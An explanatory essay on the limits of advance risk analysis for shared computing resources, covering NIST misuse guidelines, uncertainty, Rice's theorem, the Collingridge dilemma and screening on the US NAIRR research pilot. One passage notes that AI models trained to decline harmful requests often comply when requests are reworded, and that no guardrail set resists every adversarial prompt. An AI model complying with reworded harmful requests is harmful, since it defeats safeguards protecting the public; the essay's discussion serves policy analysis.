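# Can advance risk analysis foresee every harmful use of a shared computing resource?

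## What advance risk analysis does, and why a general-purpose computer strains it

A shared computing resource is computing power that one operator provides to many users, who choose what to run on it. Examples include university supercomputers, research clouds, commercial clouds and AI models hosted online. The operator owns the machines and sets the terms of use. Most of what users run is useful or at least harmless, but some of it is harmful, and the same machine can run both equally well. This is called "dual use".

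An operator can act against harmful uses before or after they begin. In ex ante risk analysis, it identifies and weighs possible harms before opening a resource or approving a project. The US national research cloud, for example, screens projects before they start. In ex post response, the operator acts once a use has begun or done damage, and can investigate, suspend an account, impose a penalty or change its rules. Both require money and staff, and an institution that trusts its screening has less reason to pay for monitoring. How far an operator can rely on screening depends on whether anyone can predict what people will do with a machine that runs any program.

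Operators of shared computing resources commonly use a few measures to govern them. An acceptable use policy states in writing what users may and may not do. Under tiered access, the operator applies more scrutiny when a user requests more computing power or when the data or model is more sensitive. Revocation means withdrawing a user's access, or the resource itself, after release. Stewardship is responsibility for a resource throughout its life, including tracking what people do with it and changing its terms of use.

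### The steps of an analysis

Advance risk analysis follows much the same procedure in most fields. The analyst lists uses and users, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, chooses safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a detailed version for AI. Foundation models are large AI models that learn from broad data and can take on many different tasks. The guidelines mainly address the companies that build them, with smaller roles for cloud providers and hosting platforms, but the same logic applies to a supercomputer with little change.

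Advance risk analysis starts before the model exists, when the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models" (similar models already in use) and how people have misused them. The developer then uses that forecast to write threat profiles. Each profile names an actor, a harm, the chain of tasks that leads from one to the other, and the tasks in which the model would help. One capability can need several profiles. In NIST's example, a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

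For each profile the developer then estimates likelihood and impact. NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude, and counts only the marginal risk, which is whatever the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. The simplest composite is an expected harm, added up over the *n* profiles on the list:

*R* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a harm and *h* is its size. Suppose an operator estimates that stolen accounts have a 2% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage. This risk adds $10,000 a year to the total, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $5,000 a year. One weakness of the method is that a harm the analyst leaves off the list adds nothing to the total, and estimating the other terms more carefully does not correct the omission.

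Safeguards come next. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups current practice into five types: filtering the training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. A supercomputing centre would instead use identity checks, quotas and network restrictions. NIST advises developers to get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, chiefly by red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker. It says the team should have expertise, time and resources comparable to a real attacker's, and that developers should make the team's task easier to compensate for any shortfall.

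The risk that remains after this is the residual risk, and the decision depends on it. If it exceeds what the organisation will tolerate, the developer can add safeguards, narrow the release or delay it. NIST also suggests a margin of safety, wider for more serious harms or less certain estimates, because attackers keep learning after release.

The procedure continues after the decision. Developers should watch for misuse, plan their responses to "plausible novel scenarios", protect people who report problems, and add threat profiles as research identifies new threats. So even this worked-out form of ex ante analysis includes a good deal of ex post response, and NIST warns that following every step cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the model.

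AI 800-1 remains a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, with comments open until March 15, 2025. In early December 2026, the news list of the NIST centre responsible for AI 800-1 still showed the second draft but no final text. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides on later documents in the series, which cover evaluation, statistics and monitoring after deployment, but the slides did not cover AI 800-1. The draft is therefore a good guide to how a careful analysis would run, but poor evidence of what any particular operator does.

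### Three different failures

The ways an operator can fail to foresee a harmful use have little in common. When such a use comes to light, critics tend to say the operator should have foreseen it, and the operator tends to say nobody could have. Both claims treat these different failures as the same.

A harmful use may occur because it was unforeseen, meaning that no one responsible for the resource had identified it beforehand. In NIST's terms, the threat profile was missing. It may also occur through misjudgement, when the profile existed but someone put the probability or the damage too low. In the remaining case, the operator identified the use and judged it about right but did not prevent it, perhaps because the safeguard broke, cost too much or would have driven away legitimate users.

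The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More imagination, or a more varied group of reviewers, might help with a missing profile. Misjudgement calls for better data on past incidents. Neither remedy helps an institution that knew the danger but lacked the money or the will to act, and another risk assessment there may only repeat a warning it has already received.

Telling the failures apart afterwards is harder than defining them. A harm looks obvious once it has happened, so the best evidence of what staff foresaw is a document written before the event. The absence of a document proves less, since staff may have discussed the danger without writing it down. A use can also count as unforeseen even if someone elsewhere had thought of it. If a security researcher described the attack years earlier but the warning never reached the people who ran the machine, they still didn't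 foresee the use, although that is a weak excuse for missing it.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The formula above works only if someone can supply the numbers. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy at the University of Sussex, has extended the scheme. In the version given by IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*, an essay that draws on Stirling, an analyst under risk knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the analyst knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, the analyst does not know what the outcomes might be.

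A computing centre deals with all of these at once. Disk failures are a matter of risk in Knight's sense, because the centre has years of records on them. It also knows that a foreign intelligence service might steal an account, but it can't sensibly estimate how often that will happen. Uses that nobody has foreseen are cases of ignorance, whereas misjudgement can happen under risk or uncertainty.

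Stirling complained in *Nature* in 2010 that expert advisers, even when they admit to not knowing, tend to reduce the unknowns to measurable "risk". In a table of threat profiles, a probability taken from a thousand incidents looks the same as one somebody guessed in a meeting. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that the same calculation can give very different answers under different assumptions, so interested parties have good reason to pick the assumptions that suit them. NIST tells developers to flag areas of uncertainty when they communicate an assessment, but they cannot flag uncertainty about a threat that is missing from the table.

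### Why the uses resist listing

Analysts face ignorance in every field, but several arguments, some much stronger than others, suggest that they face an unusual amount of it in computing.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single device that reads a description of any other computing machine and then imitates it. Modern computers are universal machines in this sense, apart from their finite memory. A lathe or a centrifuge limits its owner to a family of related tasks, but an operator who rents out a general-purpose computer lets customers run any program that fits within the time and memory allowed, including programs no one has written yet. The hardware therefore does almost nothing to narrow the range of programs. The range of harms may be narrower, because much of the damage a program can do requires something besides computation, such as a network connection, a stolen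 file or a victim, and an operator can restrict some of these.

Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, defined generativity in "The Generative Internet" (2006) and a later book as a system's capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences. A system is more generative the more it makes difficult tasks easier, adapts to many tasks, is easy to learn and obtain, and lets people pass their inventions on to others. The personal computer and the Internet score highly on all of these, unlike a kitchen appliance. Zittrain's account adds to Turing's a reason to expect surprises in practice, because many people with different aims can try things without asking permission, and others can quickly use what one person discovers. The openness that produced the web also let in viruses and spam, so an operator who filters contributions heavily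 enough to exclude the bad surprises will lose good ones too. NIST makes a similar point about foundation models, which end up in domains and products that their developers never considered.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the more radical claim that no algorithm could list all the uses of a screwdriver, or be relied on to find a new one, because their number is indefinite (*Beyond Reductionism Twice*, 2013). *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) applies the idea to organs. The lungs of certain fish took in some water, and a sac holding both air and water could then evolve into a swim bladder, which keeps a fish at its depth. Nobody looking at the lung could have listed that function beforehand, and once the bladder existed, worms or bacteria might evolve to live in it. On this view, observers of evolution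 know neither what will happen nor what can happen.

This is a persuasive description of invention, but it does not prove that operators cannot list harmful uses. The 2012 paper is about biological evolution, and at the crucial step it assumes that nobody could name every adaptation humans might acquire in the next three million years. Listing uses is also possible in principle. A program that prints every possible English sentence would, given enough time, print a description of every use of a screwdriver that English can describe. But it could not pick out the sentences that describe something workable, so the obstacle is recognition more than enumeration. An operator has an easier job than Kauffman's imagined lister in one respect, because it needs only the uses that do serious harm.

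Risk analysis is also harder because attackers, unlike evolution, can read the operator's published list of forbidden uses and avoid those descriptions. NIST observes that AI models which have learned to decline harmful requests will often comply if the user rewords them. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the truths that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove, to show that no set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. In its March 2026 slides, NIST reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers, and described its own system for evolving new attacks by automated search. In June, NIST (2026) presented a Gödel-style proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Because attackers adapt, the probability *p* of an attack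 changes in response to the safeguards the analyst chooses, whereas the failure rate of a disk is roughly fixed.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If people cannot list the uses, a machine could inspect each program as it arrives, but there is a mathematical limit to what it could determine. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what the program computes, not the text of its code. An algorithm can easily check some properties of the text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

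Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform some forbidden operation. Suppose an algorithm could do this. Then for any program *M*, we could write a new program that first simulates *M* and then performs the forbidden operation. The new program would perform that operation exactly when *M* stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

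Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that must approve programs before they run. If a program breaks a simple prohibition, watching it run will eventually expose the violation, because the forbidden act is itself conclusive evidence. But no finite rulebook can certify all the programs that never commit the act. For example, a program might check the even numbers from four upwards and misbehave only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who certified it would have proved the conjecture. Confidentiality, which requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, is even harder to check because there is no general way to confirm either violations or compliance.

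The theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, or to refuse all programs outside a class that is easy to check. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper does not need a verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction proved to be a problem with adversarial programs rather than typical ones, so it is less of a concern for an operator with honest users than for one with attackers.

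If a job may run for only *T* steps, the operator can find out whether it will misbehave in that time by running it for *T* steps in an isolated environment. But Pérez-Acle also proves that any checker that is always right must do roughly that much work on some programs. In the worst case, then, analyzing a program beforehand is no faster than running it under guard and blocking any forbidden act it attempts. Within this narrow setting, that is a mathematical argument for monitoring jobs as they run rather than screening them beforehand.

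The setting is narrow because harm depends on how a program is used as well as on what it does. Software that guesses passwords does the same thing for a company auditing its own accounts and for a burglar. Even a perfect inspector of program behaviour could not tell these uses apart without knowing who was running the software and with whose permission. A committee that reviews projects mostly asks about people, data and purposes, and Rice's theorem does not limit what it can learn about those. The committee can still be wrong, because applicants may lie or change their plans.

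### How much a broad category can cover

One reply to the arguments about listing is that an operator need not name every harmful use if it can name a category that contains them. A rule against the theft of computing time covers every way of stealing it, including ways that depend on later inventions. Acceptable use policies rely heavily on such categories, forbidding unlawful activity or interference with other users and leaving the details to be settled as cases arise.

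The reply refutes the strongest version of the claim that foresight is impossible. But a broad category mainly gives the operator authority to suspend an offender without first amending the rules. To choose a safeguard, an analyst needs to know how likely the new use is, which users will attempt it and what it will look like in the logs. A broad category does not provide that information, even if it covers every case, as a ban on "harmful use" does.

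Whether an operator foresaw a use therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. A reasonable standard would require a description specific enough to guide some precaution, such as a check on applicants or an alarm on a certain pattern of activity. A use covered only by a catch-all clause was forbidden in advance, but it probably shouldn't count as foreseen.

### The Collingridge dilemma

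Some uses may only become visible in practice, and by then the operator may be unable to do much about them. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are plain, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a new computing service can adopt almost any terms in its first week, but it has no users to learn from. Some years later it has plenty of evidence, but also customers whose work would stop if the terms changed.

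Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect to be wrong and to prefer choices they can easily correct, rather than try harder to predict. He recommended flexible designs, small steps, decisions shared among many people, and ways to find errors quickly. For a computing operator, this might mean short, renewable allocations or a trial with a few users before general release. Several of NIST's suggested safeguards follow the same pattern. A developer can offer a model through its own servers and study the results before letting anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The order matters because a developer can revoke access to a hosted model, sometimes just by closing an account, but, as NIST notes, the options for rolling back or containing a model are very limited once its weights are widely available.

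Correcting misuse after it happens requires monitoring to detect it, which costs money and intrudes on users' privacy. Correction also works only if the first mistake is survivable, as when someone steals a month of computing time. Where a single failure would be irreparable, as with a biological weapon, advance analysis and outright refusal are still useful. In other cases, the balance between screening and response depends on the resource and on what has gone wrong before.

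Four questions help in reading that record. Which uses had the operator foreseen in enough detail to guide a precaution? Which did it fail to prevent, and had the people in charge not thought of them, misjudged them, or knowingly allowed them? Who discovered the use: the operator through its own monitoring, or a user, a victim or a journalist? What could the responsible institution still do once it knew?

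## Screening projects on the US national AI research cloud

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data and AI models that many of them could not otherwise afford. Well before it opened, its planners and their critics argued about how to screen users. NAIRR has since supported hundreds of projects, so it is now possible to see which screening proposals its operators adopted.

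### From a planning law to an operations centre

In January 2021 Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act as part of a defence bill. The law created a task force to plan a computing service, but not the service itself. The idea came from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which had proposed a "National Research Cloud" with 21 other universities. Supporters feared that only large companies and a few rich universities could still afford advanced AI research. Two-thirds of new AI PhDs were going into industry, according to *Building a National AI Research Resource*, HAI's white paper on how to design the cloud (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021).

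The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, and the White House science office appointed twelve people to the task force in June 2021. They held 11 public meetings, asked twice for public comments and published their plan in January 2023. The full service would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). An independent "operating entity" would run it day to day on $55 million to $65 million a year.

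In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NSF 90 days to start a smaller pilot version of the research cloud, and NSF (2024) announced in January that it had met the deadline. At first, reviewers decided on proposals every two weeks, as the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) told applicants. By May they were deciding monthly and granting twelve-month awards, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024).

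In its first 18 months the pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with resources from NSF, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). That document called for bids to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won, and will run the new centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the award on 1 September 2026 and said the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. NSF counts over 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. The totals of 800 and 900 probably differ because Bruch's includes educators.

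The award provides $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. That is about an eighth of the lowest sum the Task Force thought an operating entity would need. The comparison is rough because NSF currently pays other teams to handle the pilot's applications and user support. Even so, a centre with this budget could hire few people to judge the ethics of research.

### Stanford's case against reviewing every project

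US universities have institutional review boards, committees that check research on human subjects before it starts. Much AI research falls outside their review because it uses public or anonymous data. An ethics review of every NAIRR project would cover this research, but Ho and colleagues advised against one for three reasons.

One reason not to review every project was the burden. The plan was to give most faculty members a basic amount of computing automatically, without the paperwork of a grant, and reviewing every project would have defeated that purpose. Reviewers would also often have had little to assess, since people who are only asking for computer time may not yet know exactly what they will do with it.

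They also argued that research changes after approval, and that many ethical problems come from design decisions researchers make once the work is under way. For example, whether a model treats some group unfairly depends heavily on its training data. A reviewer would have to study that data at length to find out, and a proposal seldom contains enough detail for that.

Their remaining objection concerned academic speech. NAIRR is a government programme, and if officials can use a vague ethics standard to deny computing to unethical research, they can also use it to deny computing to research they dislike. The standard could change with each administration. A university committee does not pose quite the same danger, which is one reason the government leaves human-subjects review to universities.

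Ho and colleagues proposed requiring an ethics statement from anyone who wanted more than the basic amount of computing or access to restricted data, instead of a general review. The applicant would describe the project's possible social harms and how to reduce them. An expert panel would already be reading these applications, so the statements would add little work. For all other research, they proposed a complaints process modelled on the one the federal Office of Research Integrity uses for scientific misconduct.

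A complaint could end in revocation. The complainant would have to submit written evidence that the research manifestly violated the ethical standards of its own discipline, and NAIRR's leaders and lawyers would take part in the decision. Ho and colleagues set this bar high because they were concerned about academic speech. They also wanted a professional ethics staff protected from political interference.

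Stanford had lobbied for the 2021 law, as the white paper discloses, and its faculty stood to gain from light rules. That is a reason to check the paper's arguments, but not to dismiss them. The argument that research changes is sound, but it supports adding later checks rather than dropping the early ones. The worry about speech applies to revocation as well as advance screening, since both let a government body judge the ethics of research. Revocation is arguably safer, because officials must point to something a researcher has done.

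Ethics statements depend on applicants' honesty. In a chapter on security, the white paper warns that people might pose as researchers and use their computing credits to mine cryptocurrency. Such a person could easily write a good ethics statement. NAIRR's planners foresaw this misuse in some detail, but the remedy is to check identities and monitor what the machines are doing.

### What a review of every project would catch

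The burden of a general review depends mostly on how rare harmful projects are. In an invented example, a research cloud has 10,000 projects, 10 of them harmful. Its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful projects and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. That means they catch 8 harmful projects, miss 2, and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones.

Suppose more generally that a share *b* of all projects is harmful, and that reviewers flag a share *s* of the harmful projects and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is then

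*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, about 1.6% of flags are correct, or one in 63. Investigators would have to check all 508 flagged projects or turn away hundreds of harmless ones. Perfect detection would catch only 2 more harmful projects, while cutting the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would leave investigators about 100 harmless projects to clear instead of 500.

Suppose that half the harmful uses arise only after approval, because a researcher changes plans or someone else misuses the results. Only 5 harmful projects are then detectable at the start, and reviewers catch 4 of them. They still flag about 500 harmless projects.

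Whether this review is worth doing depends on how much damage the harmful projects would do. If each false flag costs $1,000 in staff time and delay, 500 of them cost $500,000. The review then pays for itself only if the average harmful project would do more than $62,500 of damage with 8 catches, or $125,000 with 4. Neither figure includes the cost of reading 10,000 applications. The theft of a month of computing time might well do less damage than that, but help with a biological weapon could do far more. Stanford's argument about burden is therefore strong against a general ethics review but weak against a narrow check for catastrophic projects, which would also flag fewer harmless ones.

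The pilot's focus areas include research on AI safety, security and privacy, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Proposals to study how to break AI systems resemble plans for an attack, so a cautious reviewer would probably flag them by mistake more often than most other proposals.

### Review that rises with computing power

One way to reduce the false flags is to review only the projects that could do the most damage. Writing for GovAI, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* that NAIRR identify these projects by the amount of computing power they request.

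Users with small requests would describe their plans and agree to a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check whether they were doing what they had said. The largest projects would be subject to an extended review, NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, and rules on publishing and using the resulting model. NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-teaming. Another option would be to let a few dozen researchers try a model first and pay them for any flaws they found.

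Heim and Anderljung chose computing power because AI systems tend to perform better when developers use more of it in training, and more capable systems have more uses, good and bad. Computing power is also easy to measure, whereas researchers have no agreed measure of data quality. Most importantly, reviewers don't have to predict what a system will be used for. If they sorted projects by stated purpose, they might approve a drug discovery tool that can also be used to design toxic substances. Measuring computing power helps an operator who cannot list the uses of a general-purpose machine but already knows the size of each request.

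The proposal depends on harmful projects being more common among large ones. In the invented example, suppose that 500 of the 10,000 projects are large and that 5 of the 10 harmful ones are among them. Reviewing only the large projects would catch 4 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 25 others, which is half the catches of a general review with a twentieth of the false flags. If harmful projects are no more common among the large ones than elsewhere, the 500 will contain only half a harmful project on average, and the review will achieve almost nothing.

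The risk of harm probably does rise with a project's size when the project trains a large general-purpose model from scratch. The link is weaker when a project adapts an existing model, which Heim and Anderljung themselves expected academics to do increasingly often. They estimated that one published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, used less than $100 of computing. Someone who wanted to use the same model to write propaganda could have started on a similar budget and stayed in the lowest tier.

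Heim and Anderljung also wanted NAIRR to host large models on its own servers, so that researchers could send queries without receiving a copy. Users would have to apply for access to the models most open to misuse, and NAIRR would monitor queries for suspicious patterns, such as large amounts of political content. These controls would not cover models that users download elsewhere and bring to NAIRR.

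Setting the threshold is also difficult. Heim and Anderljung suggested starting from a fraction of the computing used to train the most advanced models. The level would vary by field, since leading protein-folding models need much less computing than language models. They also reported that the amount used by the most advanced models had doubled roughly every six months since 2012. At that pace, a threshold set as a fixed fraction would quadruple every year. A project that needed review one year could fall below the threshold the next, although its model would be no less dangerous.

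A user might also divide a large job among several providers, because NAIRR is a federation of many separate machines. Matt Sheehan, Andrew Critch and two colleagues proposed a remedy called "compute accounting" in a public comment, which appears in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). Every provider would record usage in the same unit, the number of arithmetic operations. NAIRR would ask for more documentation as usage grew and could audit the largest projects. A common record would make it harder to hide a large project by splitting it up, if NAIRR could link the accounts to one another.

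Spot checks are the part of the GovAI proposal that covers small projects, and they can detect a change of plan after approval. However, random checks will find few harmful projects. In the invented example, checking 500 projects at random would find an average of 0.5 harmful ones, even if the checkers made no mistakes. Most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, which should work better on someone knowingly mining cryptocurrency than on a researcher who sees nothing wrong with their project.

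### Attention that continues after approval

A spot check can establish whether users are doing what they proposed, but it cannot prevent harm that begins when other people build on the results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, addressed this problem in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. He and two colleagues had examined almost 1,000 research papers and concluded that a dataset's creators can foresee some of its harmful uses but not all.

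Researchers often extend datasets that others have published. For example, adding race labels to a collection of faces makes it possible to train software that tracks members of ethnic minorities through surveillance cameras. Whoever approved the original collection would have reviewed it without those labels. Narayanan therefore recommended stewardship of datasets for as long as people use them, which can be decades, and thought NAIRR was well placed to provide it for the datasets it hosts.

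Some measures are simple. NAIRR could maintain a way for dataset creators and users to contact each other, because creators have withdrawn prominent datasets over ethical concerns with no way to tell the people who had already downloaded them. It could give each dataset a permanent identifier, so that anyone could find the papers that used it and check them for misuse. It could also review more closely any project that planned to release a new dataset or a trained model, since the release in effect republishes the original data.

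Princeton CITP also lists a place to report ethical violations. The author argued that without one, journalists, advocates and researchers have to raise a public outcry and hope that the creators respond. A reporting channel would let NAIRR learn of harms that no reviewer had imagined, because a person only has to notice a harm to report it.

Narayanan was more favourable to advance review than Ho and colleagues were, arguing that impact statements could be worthwhile even if nobody used them to decide on an application, because writing one makes the applicant think. NAIRR might go further and make approval depend on a light ethical review, for which Stanford's university-run programme offered a model. Narayanan claimed only that such a review could prevent lapses that look obvious in hindsight.

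Stewardship takes work that few people are eager to fund, and like revocation, it becomes less effective once copies have spread. It helps most where the data stay on NAIRR's machines or where users would willingly stop once they learned of a problem.

Anyone who monitors how NAIRR is used or receives reports about it needs to know what counts as harm. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, argued that NAIRR and its advisers should define harm and continually update the definition. The definition should include at least severe bias, political disinformation and hate speech, according to the company's *AI Policy @🤗: Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* (2022). In its full comment to the Task Force, Hugging Face added that NAIRR should closely monitor or restrict datasets and models made to cause harm or containing too much harmful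 material. It also wanted lawyers to write licences that would let NAIRR act against misuse.

The best argument for a changing definition of harmful use is that a fixed one can cover only the harms its drafters knew about. A specific, regularly revised list gives users and monitors more to act on than a broad ban on "harmful use", and it can include each new kind of misuse once someone has found it.

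Frequent revision can be unfair, because a project could comply when it started and break the rules a year later. NAIRR could avoid this by giving notice and applying new rules only to new or renewed awards, though it would then have to tolerate some known harms for a while. Stanford's concern about speech is harder to address, because two administrations might define "political disinformation" in opposite ways, and a list that officials can revise at any time gives them many opportunities to do so. Independent advisers and published reasons for each change would reduce that danger but not remove it.

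### The case for a pause

All these proposals assumed that the government should build NAIRR. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which both research the social effects of technology, asked the government to reconsider. They argued that rules on access would do little to prevent harm after a model left the research environment. A company could take a model that academics had trained on NAIRR and sell it for a purpose that nobody had approved, and corporate secrecy might keep the public from finding out.

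They also objected to the likely suppliers. In the short to medium term, they argued, only the large technology companies could provide the computing NAIRR needed. A programme meant to reduce those companies' control over AI research would therefore send them public money, make researchers more dependent on their tools, and make the companies harder to regulate.

The two organisations recommended pausing NAIRR until the government had settled the ethical and privacy problems, especially those of opening government data to researchers. They suggested spending the money instead on scholarships, neglected fields that study how AI affects people, experts to work inside federal agencies, and forums where the communities most affected could influence decisions. If NAIRR went ahead anyway, they wanted reviewers with the expertise, independence, authority and resources to judge proposals and monitor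 approved projects.

Collingridge's dilemma is the best argument for their position. Before NAIRR opened, Congress could easily have changed or dropped the plan, but doing so now would take away resources that hundreds of research teams rely on. However, a pause produces little evidence. A small pilot, which NSF eventually chose, could reveal problems while the stakes were low, provided somebody recorded what went wrong.

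The prediction about suppliers was partly right. The pilot relies on private companies, but they contribute resources in kind, and it also uses supercomputers that NSF had already paid for. Counts of projects and partners cannot show whether researchers have become more dependent on the companies' tools.

### What the Task Force recommended

The NAIRR Task Force did not pause, but it took up parts of most of the other proposals. It recommended an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, including experts on privacy and civil rights. The board would handle complaints and evaluate how users were treating ethical questions. With the operating entity, it would write criteria for judging research proposals by their effect on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and NAIRR would publish them. This recommendation covered research proposals in general, so as written it went further than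 Stanford's ethics statements.

Anyone with a concern about research on NAIRR should have an "early, easy, safe, and confidential" way to report it. All users would complete training every year. A public register would list each project's team, data, questions and methods, giving outsiders enough information to notice a problem. The board might have been slow, since it was required to meet only twice a year, and much of the work on complaints would have fallen to staff.

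The Task Force also wanted larger requests to face stricter review. A request for about $1,000 of computing would need only a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. Experts would meet every quarter to review larger requests, for which applicants would describe their work, funding and computing needs. This resembles the GovAI proposal in form, but the experts would mainly be rationing a scarce resource. A project can have scientific merit and a sound budget and still be dangerous, and only the separate criteria on privacy and civil rights would have made the experts consider harm.

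### What NSF adopted

The pilot's procedures were much less thorough. Reviewers of the first call considered how well a project fitted the pilot's aims, whether it was ready to start and needed the resources, and whether the team had the right experience. None of these criteria concerns harm. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* did provide for publishing the name of each project's leader with a title and abstract. They also required a final report and updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months. The reports gave the operators a little information after approval, and the published details gave the public a partial version of the Task Force's register. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much computing applicants could request.

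NSF could have added the missing parts when it wrote the call for bids for the Operations Center. The programme description details the centre's duties, from a new web portal to outreach and performance measures, but includes no ethics board, ethics review of projects or process for complaints about research. The centre must set security requirements and follow principles of research integrity, which NSF defines as openness, reciprocity and transparency. It must also organise a forum where users can share advice and comment on the service. The suggested performance measures include numbers of users, patents, start-ups and conference papers, but not incidents of misuse.

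The duties Bruch listed when the award became public include a user forum and "feedback channels", meant to adapt NAIRR to its community's needs. A user could presumably raise an ethical concern there, but a member of the public harmed by a project would not be part of that community. NSF may still create an advisory board for the whole programme. The centre also has twelve months from the award to submit a plan for taking over applications and user support, so it could still propose an ethical check or a reporting channel.

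The acceptable use terms provide more power to respond. The closest published example is ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). ACCESS is a national programme that allocates time on research computers, and the Task Force recommended its practices as a model for the open part of NAIRR. The policy shows how a closely related service governs its users, but it does not mention NAIRR, so NAIRR users may not all have accepted the same terms.

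ACCESS users must keep to the goals of their approved request and may not use the machines for financial gain or anything unlawful. They accept the terms again every twelve months. Project leaders must vet everyone they add to a project. The programme logs activity for monitoring and security, and both it and the computing centres can suspend or end a user's access. Users must immediately report any suspected security breach or misuse of passwords and other credentials. The policy has no similar procedure for reporting unethical research and does not require an ethics review.

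These terms would easily cover cryptocurrency mining, which breaks the rule against financial gain and departs from the approved project. They would also cover a researcher who won approval for one study and secretly ran another. But a researcher who openly proposed adding racial labels to a set of faces, did so lawfully and published the result would have kept every rule, even if a government later used the data to track a minority. The policy gives the operator clear grounds to act against deception and theft, but much weaker grounds when a researcher openly proposes harmful work.

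Other institutions provide some of the missing oversight. Universities still review research on human subjects and investigate scientific misconduct, and journals and conferences can refuse a paper. Anyone with a complaint can write to NSF or to the researcher's university. Ho and colleagues and Narayanan knew about these channels in 2021 and 2022, but they proposed additional ones because much AI research falls outside them.

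Without public figures on misuse, it is hard to judge how much the gap matters. In announcing the Operations Center, neither NSF nor Bruch said how many projects reviewers had refused on ethical grounds, operators had suspended, or people had complained about. If one project in a thousand were harmful, as in the invented example, about 900 projects would include roughly one. The pilot may have had none, or one that nobody was able to notice.

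## How much researchers and reviewers foresee: Stanford's ethics review and a study of datasets

Since 2020 Stanford University has run the kind of light ethics review that Narayanan recommended for NAIRR but NSF did not adopt. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines proposals for grants from HAI, the Stanford institute behind the original idea of a national research cloud. The grants pay for research rather than computing time, but the panel, much like a committee at a computing centre, must judge from a few pages what harm a project might do. The ESR keeps the applicants' statements and the panel's comments, so it is possible to compare what each foresaw.

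### A grant that waits for a review

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed the review, explain in *ESR* (2021) that HAI withholds the money until applicants complete it. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also name principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and say how their own design applies them. The review's designers added this last requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

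HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel the ones it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which applicants must reply. Its chairs correspond or meet with those applicants until the panel is satisfied. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

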